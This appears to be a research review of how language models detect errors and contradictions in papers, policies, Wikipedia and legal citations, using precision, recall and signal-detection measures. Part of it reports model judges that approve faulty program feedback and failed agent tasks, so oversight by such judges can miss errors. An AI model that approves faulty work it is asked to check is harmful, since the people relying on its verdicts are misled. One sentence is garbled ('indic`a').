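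To measure recall, they had to return to planted errors. They made three faulty copies of each of five papers they had co-written, with six mistakes in each copy, and the checker found 60% of the 90 mistakes. It did best on mathematics (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%). The precision figure comes from natural errors in 60 papers, and the checker's recall on those papers is unknown.

A more recent test found broadly similar recall. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a mistake. Litvak did not measure false alarms.

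*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports very different results. Its dataset, SPOT, contains 83 papers from many fields, with 91 errors that the papers' own authors have acknowledged. All the errors were serious enough to lead to a retraction (32) or a published correction (59). The researchers gave ten models the full text and images of each paper and asked them to find every error. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-highest recall, 10.1%, with a precision of 3.1%.

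Recall is low partly because many of these errors cannot be detected from the text alone. Of the 91 errors, 27 involve a reused or manipulated image, and o3 found none of these in four attempts. Its recall was 34.6% on the 48 errors that a reader can detect without the figures.

### How unlabelled errors lower precision

Son and colleagues calculated the 6.1% precision by counting every flag as false unless it matched one of the 91 acknowledged errors. Nearly all the papers have only one such error. The published figures imply that o3 raised about 315 flags, or nearly four per paper. Even if those flags had included all 91 errors, its precision would have been only 29%.

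The 25 papers with author-corrected errors in the study by Lovering and colleagues show how much the rule can matter. The published percentages imply that GPT-5 raised 97 flags in these papers:

| Flags in the 25 papers | Number |
|---|---|
| Match the error the authors corrected | 12 |
| Real, but on no list before the grading | 56 |
| Judged not real, or unsure | 29 |

The same 97 flags have a precision of 12% (12/97) if only the known errors count, and 70% (68/97) if graders check every flag. Unlabelled errors always lower measured precision in this way, and the effect is largest when the list of known errors is short and the text contains many others.

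Son and colleagues concluded that this problem hardly affects their results. They had experts in mathematics and materials science check what o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged in a few of the papers, and only one flag outside the official list was correct. It concerned a surface area printed in square centimetres that should have been in square metres.

The flags described in detail look poor. One mathematics paper had been withdrawn by its authors because of a gap in its central argument, and both models objected only to the one section that the gap did not affect. In a chemistry paper, o3 reported a contradiction between an ideal acid concentration of 0.006–0.016 M and the 0.2 M that the chemists had used. The first figure was for the final mixture and the second for the acid before they added it, so the two did not conflict.

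Still, a few papers are weak evidence that every other flag in the collection is wrong, especially since graders confirmed most of GPT-5's flags in the other two studies of research papers. But GPT-5 is newer than o3, and machine learning papers may be easier for it to check than papers in pure mathematics or chemistry. It is safest to treat 6.1% as a lower limit on o3's precision on these papers and the true figure as unknown.

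### Recall without a full list of errors

Recall is harder to measure than precision because nobody knows how many natural errors a long text contains. Graders can correct a precision figure by checking more flags, but checking flags won't uncover errors that nobody has flagged.

Researchers therefore count either planted errors or errors that people later noticed. Planting errors gives a reliable count, but only of the planted ones. Errors that people later noticed are natural, but those people may have noticed the easy ones, or different ones from those a model would notice. GPT-5's recall was 64% on the planted errors in FIND, 48% on errors that authors had corrected, and 7% on the analysts' errors in long tables. The documents also differ, so these results don't prove that natural errors are harder to find, but they do mean that recall measured on planted errors may not apply to real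 documents.

A list that a model helped to compile creates the opposite problem, because the errors the model missed are probably missing from the list too. In the extreme case, a model scored only against its own confirmed flags would have a recall of 100%.

### Contradictions across Wikipedia

Something like this may have happened in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, by Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues. Their tool, CLAIRE, takes a fact from Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for statements that contradict it. For example, one table gave 1492 as the year the title Duke of Châtellerault was created, but according to the accompanying text, the first duke received it in 1515. He was born in 1492, which presumably explains the error.

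The researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 random facts. It flagged 44, and they confirmed 23 of these by hand, a precision of 52%. They conclude that at least 3.3% of the facts in the English Wikipedia contradict another fact, with a margin of error of 1.7 points at 99% confidence. This is a minimum because CLAIRE will have missed some contradictions. If the true share is near 3.3%, random flags would be right about one time in thirty, so 52% is a good result. In a small trial, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 65% more inconsistencies in the same time with CLAIRE than with other tools of their choice.

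To measure recall, the researchers built WikiCollide, a collection of 955 facts, and labelled 331 of them as contradicting something else in Wikipedia. They tested CLAIRE on half of these facts and reported its accuracy and F1. Those scores and the number of facts in each group imply a recall of about 86% and a precision of about 59%, the reverse of the usual pattern.

The true recall is probably lower. The researchers began with 89,300 facts and kept only those for which an automatic search had found something that seemed to conflict. Annotators then labelled the remaining facts using evidence that CLAIRE had gathered. If CLAIRE's search did not find a contradiction, they would probably have labelled the fact as consistent, and the miss would not have counted.

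The same selection made false alarms more likely, because facts that had survived the search for conflicts were harder to clear. CLAIRE wrongly flagged about 42% of the consistent facts in the test half, compared with about 3% of the random facts that the researchers did not confirm as contradictory. It often confused people or things with the same name, and it also made mistakes with rounded numbers, translated titles, and facts that were true at different times.

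The result also depended on the underlying model and the cut-off. CLAIRE gives each fact a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 on the other half of the collection. On that half, CLAIRE running on GPT-4o had a recall of about 86% and a precision of about 56%. Replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o3-mini, with the same prompt, lowered recall to about 50% and raised precision to 60%.

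### Privacy policies

Precision and recall were both low when Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026, *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to find contradictions in the privacy policies of ten popular apps, including TikTok, WhatsApp and ChatGPT. They used a simple prompt and a detailed one that defined "contradiction".

| Model and prompt | Precision |
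|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, simple | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.2, detailed | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, simple | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, detailed | 25.0% |

The four combinations produced 120 flags in total (or 125, based on the paper's average). An older program built for this purpose did even worse, since all five of its flags were wrong.

The definition greatly reduced GPT-5.2's false flags. With the simple prompt, four of its 44 flags were right, and with the detailed one, five of 19 were. Without a definition, the models tended to flag superficial differences. For example, one flagged WhatsApp's policy for naming an Irish company as the provider for European users and an American one as the contact for privacy questions, though both can be true.

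The grading was strict, which accounts for some of the gap between these figures and the 52.5% in FIND. Two of the researchers checked every flag and counted any that were still borderline after discussion as false. But they were more lenient with TikTok's policy. It rules out sharing personal information for "cross-context behavioral advertising", meaning adverts based on what people do on other companies' sites and apps, but elsewhere allows sharing with business partners for purposes that include advertising. The researchers accepted this as a contradiction because the second statement might cover what the first rules out. Someone else could have rejected it, since both statements are true if the partners only do other kinds of advertising.

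The kind of error probably matters more. Most of the errors planted in FIND were numerical, which makes them easy to check. Privacy policies consist largely of permissions, prohibitions and exceptions, and whether two of them conflict depends on how broadly they are read. Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick had similarly low precision, below 14%, when As Sami and colleagues asked them to list the contradictions in local government policies.

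Aryal and colleagues could not calculate recall because they had no complete list of the contradictions in the ten policies, but their results set an upper limit on it. The four combinations found 18 different contradictions in total, 15 of which were found by only one combination. GPT-5.2 with the detailed prompt found five, so its recall was at most 28%, and lower if the policies contain contradictions that all four combinations missed.

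## Reluctant to flag, or unable to see: separating threshold from ability

A model that misses most contradictions may be unable to tell contradictory texts from consistent ones, or it may tell them apart quite well but flag only when the evidence is strong. Its recall can be the same in both cases, but the remedy differs. A model that can't tell them apart needs better reasoning, more context or replacement by a stronger model, whereas a reluctant model needs a lower threshold, which produces more false alarms as well as more hits.

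Signal detection theory separates the ability to see a contradiction from reluctance to flag it. Radar researchers and psychologists developed the theory in the mid-twentieth century, and several studies from 2026 apply it to language models.

### Two curves and a cut-off

The theory assumes that every text gives the detector some amount of evidence of a contradiction. Contradictory texts tend to give more than consistent ones, but the amounts vary. Two figures in a consistent report may look incompatible until the reader sees a footnote, and a real contradiction may be well hidden. The amounts form two overlapping bell curves, one for consistent texts and one for contradictory ones. The detector flags every text whose evidence exceeds a cut-off.

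Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the detector does no better than chance. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off, measured from the midpoint between the two centres. A positive c means a bias against flagging, and a negative c a bias towards it.

Because the curves overlap, no threshold avoids both misses and false alarms. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false alarm rate. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026), which tests when models apply a user's preferences, uses this pattern as a rule of thumb. If hits and false alarms rise together, the threshold has probably moved, but if hits fall while false alarms rise, the model has probably lost sensitivity.

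Both quantities follow from the recall H and the false alarm rate FA:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

The function z takes a share and gives the point on the standard bell curve that has that share of the area under the curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

The hypothetical model introduced earlier had a recall of 40% and a false alarm rate of 2.5%. Since z(40%) is −0.25 and z(2.5%) is −1.96, its sensitivity (d′) is 1.71 and its cut-off (c) is 1.11. With the same sensitivity but a cut-off at the halfway point (c = 0), it would catch 16 of the 20 faulty documents instead of eight. It would also wrongly flag about 16 of the 80 sound ones instead of two, so its precision would fall from 80% to about 50%.

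Low recall can also come from weak sensitivity. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of sound texts will catch 26% of the faulty ones if its sensitivity (d′) is 1, 64% if d′ is 2, and 91% if d′ is 3.

### The retrieved-document test, recalculated

Gokul and colleagues called their models "highly conservative" because precision was high and recall low. They did not calculate d′ or c, but both follow from recall and the false alarm rate, which can be derived from their published figures. The last three columns are new calculations from those figures.

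| Model and prompt | Recall | False alarms, of 700 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, basic | 29.6% | 38 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, step by step | 56.6% | 34 | 1.82 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, basic | 3.6% | 4 | 0.73 | 2.16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, step by step | 34.4% | 22 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, basic | 53.5% | 57 | 1.48 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 19.8% | 3 | 1.78 | 1.74 |
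| Llama 3.1 8B, basic | 1% | 3 | 0.34 | 2.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, step by step | 30.1% | 151 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

Every criterion is positive, so "conservative" is a fair description of the models, but it doesn't capture the large differences in their ability. The instruction to think step by step also affected each model differently.

Claude 3 Sonnet became better at detecting contradictions. Its recall nearly doubled while its false alarms fell slightly, which a change of threshold alone cannot produce. Its c also fell, mainly because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which shifts when the curves move apart. The cut-off hardly moved relative to the centre of the curve for clean sets (from 1.60 to 1.66 standard deviations).

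Llama 3.3 70B's recall fell by almost two thirds, even though its d′ did not fall, because the model now needed far more evidence before answering yes. If its d′ had stayed at 1.48 and only its criterion had risen to 1.74, its recall would have been about 16%, close to the 19.8% that Gokul and colleagues measured.

This case rests on about three false alarms, so the values are imprecise. With one false alarm instead of three, d′ would be 2.13 and c would be 1.92. With eight, they would be 1.43 and 1.56. Either way, the criterion is much higher than the original 0.65, but we can't tell from these data whether or how sensitivity changed.

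Small counts cause a second problem, since a model with no false alarms would have an infinite d′. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which treats checking AI-assisted work as a detection task, recommends the standard correction of adding one half to the number of hits or false alarms and one to the number of items. For Llama 3.3 70B, this lowers d′ slightly, from 1.78 to 1.73.

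Step-by-step reasoning raised recall from 1% to 30% for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, but the model showed no sign of better distinguishing contradictory sets from clean ones. It answered yes far more often to both. For Claude 3 Haiku, step-by-step reasoning doubled sensitivity and also lowered the threshold for answering yes.

A strict criterion is not necessarily a mistake. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cut-off with the fewest wrong verdicts is

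c = ln((1 − b) / b) / d′

where b is the base rate. For a detector with Claude 3 Sonnet's d′ of 1.82, the best c is −0.28 when 62.5% of the sets are faulty, as they were in this test. With that cut-off it would have been right about 83% of the time instead of 71%. But when only 4% of the texts are faulty, the best c is 1.74, so Claude 3 Sonnet's 0.75 would be too lax. The models had no way of knowing how many of the sets contained a contradiction.

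People can be just as reluctant as models to flag contradictions. In the ContraDoc experiment by Li and colleagues, the human readers' results give a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about 0.7. GPT-4's figures on the same 150 documents were about 1.1 and 0.8. GPT-4 was somewhat better at telling documents with contradictions from those without, and its threshold for flagging them was about the same as the readers'.

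### Similar ability, different thresholds

The models in those two experiments are old. Verma's 2026 test of legal citations allows the same calculation for newer ones. Here a hit means rejecting a citation with a wrong page number, and a false alarm means rejecting a genuine citation. These are the court-opinion results for the five models whose figures appeared earlier:

| Model | Recall, wrong page | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
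|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 1.37 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 1.39 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.3% | 7.7% | 1.28 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 1.39 | 1.04 |

GPT-4o had the highest recall and Claude Opus 4.6 the lowest, but Claude Opus 4.6 had about twice GPT-4o's sensitivity, the ability to tell right pages from wrong ones. Its sensitivity was about the same as that of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it missed more errors because it needed more evidence before flagging one. The four newer models hardly differ in ability on this task, so the choice between them is mostly about how much evidence a model should need before it flags an error.

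A d′ of 1.4 is still modest. At the halfway cut-off, a model with that d′ would catch about 76% of the wrong pages but also reject about 24% of the genuine citations. Lowering the threshold would therefore not be enough to make any of these models a dependable checker of page numbers.

### Is reluctance a fixed trait?

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, looked for a general answer across 44 open models. In their test, FlipAct, models judge whether a tool suits a situation, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule scores each action from −3 to +3 by how much closer it brings the room to normal, and "yes" is correct when the score is above zero. They measure a model's sensitivity by how steeply its "yes" answers increase with the score, and its criterion by the score at which it says "yes" half the time.

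Of the 21 models whose criterion Dong and colleagues could determine well, 18 were conservative, meaning they answered yes less often than the rule warranted. Sensitivity generally grew with size within a model family, but the criterion did not depend on size in any simple way. For example, two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10.

Part of this reluctance was a preference for answering "no". Dong and colleagues also reversed the question, asking for instance whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" favoured acting. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, the preference accounted for almost all of the apparent caution. The other twelve remained conservative after the researchers allowed for it.

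The same preference could lower recall for contradictions, because Gokul and colleagues counted only "yes" as a flag. A simple test would be to ask the models whether the documents are consistent.

However, a model's criterion on FlipAct is weak evidence of its criterion elsewhere. Dong and colleagues compared it with the models' behaviour on four other tests of when to act. The correlation was close to zero on three of the tests. It was positive on the fourth, but that result depended on three models. A model that is reluctant to recommend an action on FlipAct may therefore not be reluctant to report a contradiction.

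In their experiments, training on the correct answers raised accuracy much more than shifting the threshold did. To shift the threshold in four models, they added a fixed pattern to each model's internal activity, then trained a copy to give the same answers without it. The copies said yes more often, with no significant change in sensitivity, and accuracy on unseen FlipAct questions rose by one to five percentage points. Training on the correct answers increased sensitivity and raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points.

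But only the threshold shift, not the gain in sensitivity, carried over to other tests. It appeared in all 23 combinations of model and test that Dong and colleagues scored. The shift helped models that had started out too reluctant to act and mostly harmed those that had been too ready to act.

### How the surrounding text moves the threshold

Irrelevant material in the prompt can change the criterion too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check another assistant's restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Each recommendation either met all of the user's requirements or broke exactly one, and when it broke one, the reviews given to the model always included one that revealed the problem. The researchers varied only the "trace", the assistant's account of the steps it had supposedly taken.

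One might expect a checker to trust an answer more if it comes with a long account of careful work. The opposite happened. In these pooled results, a hit is a faulty recommendation that the checker rejected:

| Trace | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with an extra claim of verification | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

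The checkers caught nearly every error whatever the trace, but longer traces led them to reject more correct recommendations. Most of the increase came from three open-weight models. The worst affected, Qwen3-Next-80B, went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96%, while the rates for two versions of Claude Opus changed little.

These results come from prompts in which the reviews did not name the restaurant they described. In about 60% of the false alarms, the checker's stated reason for rejecting the recommendation was this omission. Adding the restaurant's name to each review eliminated that objection and greatly reduced false alarms, but they still rose with trace length in the three susceptible models.

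The large rise in false alarms is strong evidence that the threshold changed. The evidence that sensitivity stayed the same is weaker. With hits at 99% or 100%, d′ depends on a handful of misses, and the test has little room to show an improvement or a small decline. The test also used only 19 different tasks, all with the decisive evidence in plain view. A persuasive trace might still hide an error that takes some effort to find.

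### When models flag too readily

The results for the negative criteria in the restaurant study are the reverse of what Gokul and colleagues found. Catalán Gris and Gerdes found something similar in *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, where they asked GPT-5.2 to judge 235 true statements from linguistics articles and 235 false counterparts. One true statement is that all intransitive verbs in Warlpiri, an Australian language, take a subject in the absolutive case. The false version replaces "absolutive" with "ergative".

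GPT-5.2 rejected 92.3% of the false statements, but also 48% of the true ones. If each rejection counts as a flag, d′ is 1.48 and c is −0.69, which indic`a fair ability to tell true statements from false ones and a strong tendency to answer "false". Catalán Gris and Gerdes likewise attribute the pattern more to caution than to lack of knowledge.

GPT-5.2's results when it judged the statements in lists of ten also support this reading. It rejected 81% of the false statements and 31% of the true ones. Its d′ was similar, at 1.36, but its c was now only −0.20. The list instructions also differed, explicitly allowing for competing linguistic theories, so the list format may not have caused the change in c.

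In another test, the model had to choose the more accurate of two statements, one true and one false. This largely removes the threshold, because the model cannot reject both. A d′ of 1.48 predicts a correct choice about 85% of the time, and the model chose correctly 78% to 81% of the time.

The study covers one model and one journal, and some of the "true" claims depend on a particular theory of grammar, so a few of the rejections may be defensible. It also tests knowledge more than reading. A checker looking for a contradiction can read both statements, whereas GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a claim about Warlpiri was true from what it had learned in training. It may have treated "false" as the safe answer when it could not confirm a claim, just as "no" may seem the safe answer to a question about contradictions.

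A model that flags nearly everything is not always good at telling which cases deserve a flag. In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models text descriptions of financial transactions and asked which were part of a money-laundering scheme. In one of their two collections, 1,251 of the 3,753 transactions were illicit. Without worked examples, six of the seven models caught at least 97.8% of the illicit transactions.

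The models flagged nearly three times as many transactions as were illicit. Since one-third of the collection was illicit, they flagged almost everything. Precision was 33% to 34%, which is what flagging every transaction would give. The threshold was very lax, but raising it would not have helped much, because the models were hardly better than chance at telling illicit transactions from legitimate ones.

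The prompts may be part of the problem. They never marked which transaction the model was supposed to judge, and 324 of the 3,753 descriptions omitted it. Conventional machine-learning programs, which received ready-made measurements of the same transactions, reached a precision of 84.8% and a recall of 56.8%.

### Information that does not reach the answer

A model can also process the relevant information but fail to use it in its answer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows this for a different task, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text.

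In a pilot study by Laubrock, four commercial models judged whether German chat messages were written by a human or an AI, and rated their confidence. None of them labelled more than 16% of the AI-written messages as AI under any of the five prompts, but their confidence ratings were very different. Laubrock compared these ratings using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen AI message gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, and GPT-5.4-mini between 0.20 and 0.34.

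Claude Opus 4.6 could distinguish the messages but seldom answered "AI", so a lower threshold would have helped. A lower threshold would have made GPT-5.4-mini worse, because it tended to judge the human messages more AI-like than the AI ones. Its d′ would be negative, which the choice of threshold cannot cause. Low recall alone does not show whether a model's threshold is too high or its ability to distinguish the messages is poor.

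Laubrock then trained simple classifiers ("probes") to predict authorship from the internal activity of six smaller open models. The probes separated human from AI texts well even where the models' own answers did not. Probes also distinguished true from false almost perfectly in every model for some factual statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", but several models that had not yet been trained as assistants answered poorly. Assistant training corrected those answers, though on average it made the answers about authorship worse.

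Laubrock did not test contradictions, but if the same thing happens with them, some models may register a contradiction that neither a lower threshold nor a better analysis of their yes-or-no answers would reveal.

The authorship study shows that telling a model the base rate can move its threshold. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. An ideal judge's log-odds, a measure of how strongly it favours one answer, would shift by 2.77 between the two conditions. Models without assistant training shifted by less, and most models with it shifted by more. Telling a model how common errors are may therefore change how readily it flags them, but not necessarily by the right amount.

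### Where the formulas break down

The two formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for sound and faulty texts. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, checked a similar assumption on 168,000 answers that three small models gave to factual questions. The task was to separate correct answers from wrong ones, using the probability a model gave its own answer as the evidence. In every condition the evidence varied more for correct answers. The spread for wrong answers was usually between about 0.5 and 0.85 times the spread for correct ones.

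A stricter model can look more sensitive than it is if the evidence varies more for contradictory sets than for clean ones. Llama 3.3 70B's d′ appeared to rise from 1.48 to 1.78 with step-by-step reasoning. If the spread for clean sets were 0.76 times the spread for contradictory ones, that would explain the whole rise, and the reasoning would have changed only the model's threshold. Claude 3 Sonnet's improvement does not have this problem, because its false alarm rate stayed almost the same.

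Unequal spreads are likely in a collection that mixes easy and hard contradictions. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude 3 Sonnet's d′ was 1.82 overall, but 2.6 for contradictions between two documents and 1.5 for those within one.

Cacioli mainly tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, changes only the threshold, and found that it does not. As the temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the criterion moved steadily, but the AUC also rose by 0.07 to 0.15. The AUC rose because higher temperatures spread the probabilities out, which made correct and wrong answers easier to separate, and not because the models had learned anything. One model's share of correct answers fell from 59% to 34%. Instructions to be cautious also failed to change only the threshold, since they barely moved the criterion and reduced sensitivity.

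The theory fits yes-or-no questions best. When a model lists the errors in a long document, nobody knows how many opportunities for a false alarm there were, and d′ depends heavily on that number. Suppose a model finds six of ten errors in a 500-sentence report and adds five false flags. If every sentence counts as one opportunity, its d′ is 2.6. If every pair of sentences counts, there are 124,750 opportunities, and the same flags give a d′ of 4.2.

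To list contradictions, a model also has to search for them. It may miss one between pages 3 and 80 because it never compared those pages, so it had no evidence to judge against a threshold. It may also stop after finding a few errors. A lower threshold would not fix either problem.

In some cases, we can still rule out a pure change of threshold. If a new prompt produces more correct flags and fewer wrong ones, the model must have become better at telling contradictions from other text, regardless of how many opportunities it had to flag. GPT-5.2 improved in both ways on privacy policies when the prompt defined "contradiction", but it gained only one correct flag, which is weak evidence that it found more contradictions.

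## Why contradictions go unflagged: the proposed causes and their tests

Low sensitivity and a strict criterion describe how a model misses contradictions but don't explain why. Researchers have proposed several causes. The text may contain too many statements to compare. The model may continue with its task instead of flagging the contradiction, approve whatever it is asked to judge, or interpret the conflicting statements in a way that makes them consistent. People miss contradictions too, so some of these causes may not be specific to language models.

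### Too many statements to compare

A text with n statements contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Each statement can pair with n − 1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting every pair twice. Some contradictions involve three statements, and the number of possible triples grows faster still:

| Statements | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 20,708,500 |

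At one second per comparison, checking every pair of statements in a 500-statement text would take about 35 hours, and checking every triple would take about 240 days.

If models miss contradictions because they have trouble finding the conflicting statements, recall should fall as texts get longer and recover when models are shown those statements directly. There is some evidence for both. Recall on FIND, the collection by Lovering and colleagues, fell with document length, and three models in *TWIST* caught every contradiction when they saw only the relevant passages.

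But the difficulty grows much more slowly than the number of pairs. The municipal bond disclosures in FIND are about 12 times as long as the labour reports, so they contain roughly 150 times as many pairs. If GPT-5 could compare only a fixed number of pairs, its recall would have dropped from 87% to below 1%, but it dropped to 43%. Models don't work through a text pair by pair, and most pairs need no comparison because they are about different things.

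The documents in FIND also differ in ways other than length, so an experiment on people provides a cleaner test of length. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) gave 94 psychology students short texts, warned them that the texts could contain contradictions, and told them to look for any. The contradiction was always between the last two sentences. In one text, a sentence about voters often changing their party and preferred candidate was followed by one explaining "this stability" in their opinions. Half the students read only the paragraph with the contradiction, and the other half read two introductory paragraphs first.

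Students who read one paragraph found 79% of the contradictions (74 of 94), and those who read three found 51% (48 of 94). On matching texts without a contradiction, the two groups wrongly reported one in the last two sentences 15% and 19% of the time, respectively. Sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.8 to 0.9. The extra text made students worse at seeing the contradiction, with no sign that it made them more reluctant to report one. The distance between the contradictory sentences cannot explain the drop, because they were adjacent in both versions. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that the extra text gave readers more ideas to connect the last sentence to, so they were less likely to connect it to the sentence it contradicted.

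### Carrying on with the task

Most prompts don't ask a model to look for mistakes. Someone who asks how many Spanish books a library has wants a number, and a model may give one even if the question contradicts itself. If this is why contradictions go unflagged, a model should report many more of them when told to check.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, tested 15 models on PCBench, a set of 1,200 flawed maths problems. In half of them, the stated facts contradict each other. For example, 10% of a library's books are in German according to one sentence and 20% according to another. In the other half, the problem comes with a worked solution that contains a mistake. The researchers gave each model every problem twice, once as it stood and once with an instruction to check the premises for errors. These are the results for seven of the models:

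| Model | Flaws reported, no instruction | Flaws reported, told to check |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| o3-mini | 14.4% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |

All 15 models reported more flaws when instructed to check for them. With the instruction, o4-mini's rate rose from 4% to 74%. Answering "yes" more often cannot alone explain this increase, because an answer counted only if it identified the actual flaw. The model could find most of the flaws but rarely reported them without the instruction. Even then, it wrote 2.4 times as much for flawed versions of the easiest problems as for sound ones, as would be expected if it encountered the flaw and worked around it.

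A model's tendency to carry on with its task can explain only some of the misses in earlier sections, because most of those studies asked the model to look for errors. The right-hand column is the fairer comparison with those studies because it shows results when the models were told to check, and the 15 models still left between 22% and 47% of the flaws unreported. The researchers never gave this instruction with sound problems, so the number of false alarms it causes is unknown.

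*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, November 2026) reported a more extreme failure. It tested 16 open-weight models on chains of rules with meaningless names: if X0 then X1, if X1 then X2, and so on up to X5. The prompt stated that X0 holds and asked whether X5 is true, false or indeterminate. It also stated that X2 is false. This conflicts with the rules and X0, which together imply that X2 is true, and only "Indeterminate" counted as correct.

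Six of the seven instruction-tuned models, which were set up to answer briefly, scored 0.000. The seventh scored 0.003, or one correct answer in 320. The nine reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, scored between 0.075 and 0.725. When there was no contradiction, the instruction-tuned models made no mistakes, even on chains of 128 rules.

The number of combinations to check cannot explain these failures. The shortest prompts contained eight statements: five rules, one irrelevant rule, the starting fact and the contradictory line. The conflict appears only when four of them are combined, and eight statements contain only 70 sets of four.

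Still, the zeros don't show that the models failed to notice the conflict. The prompt never told them to answer "Indeterminate" if the premises conflicted. In classical logic, anything follows from contradictory premises, so "True" is a defensible answer. It was also the correct answer to every question without a contradiction, so a program that always answered "True" would get every plain chain right and every contradiction wrong, as most of the instruction-tuned models did. The instruction-tuned models could write at most 128 tokens, while the limit for the reasoning models was 6,144 or more, which may account for part of the gap between the two groups. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot establish whether a model detected the contradiction.

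Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, gave models contradictory descriptions of a fictional map, in which each place was located relative to another. They made the expected answer clear by telling the models to answer "INCONSISTENT" if they detected a contradiction. The table shows that success varied widely. It also shows how often five of the models got the east–west direction wrong on a consistent map described in the same way.

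| Model | Errors on a consistent map | Contradictions reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.7% | 58.4% |
| o1-mini | 6.3% | 91.3% |
| o4-mini | 0.0% | 98.95% |

GPT-4o did worse than a coin toss at working out directions on the consistent map, so it was unlikely to notice that the directions on another map were impossible. Its 15% detection rate seems to reflect a failure to follow the reasoning, which a lower threshold for flagging would not fix. The models that could follow the directions also reported most of the contradictions.

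Lin and colleagues give no false alarm rate for this test, so some of DeepSeek-V3's 38% may be guesses. Their 380 questions may also all concern one contradictory map, since their fictional map has 20 places, which make exactly 380 ordered pairs. If so, the percentages are weak evidence of how models would do on other maps.

The most informative results are from o4-mini, which reported almost every contradiction on the map but only 4% of the flaws in PCBench when it had no instruction to check. The problems differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that o4-mini reported so few flaws in PCBench more because the prompt didn't ask for them than because it couldn't detect them.

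### A tendency to approve

Models also miss errors when their only task is to judge. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty programs by school students. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, for instance because it suggested a wrong fix or referred to code that did not exist. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

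Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, found a similar pattern in models that judged whether an AI agent had completed a task on a website or computer. The judges saw screenshots and a record of the agent's actions for about 1,300 attempts. In one case, an agent that had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind put the first search result in the basket without comparing prices, and the judge accepted this as a success.

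The table counts a rejection as a flag. The d′ and c values are new calculations from the published rates, and the first row uses the round figures of 25% and 4%.

| Judge and task | Faulty work rejected | Sound work rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge, program feedback | 25% | 4% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, program feedback | 53.5% | 16.2% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, agent attempts | 40% | 4% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
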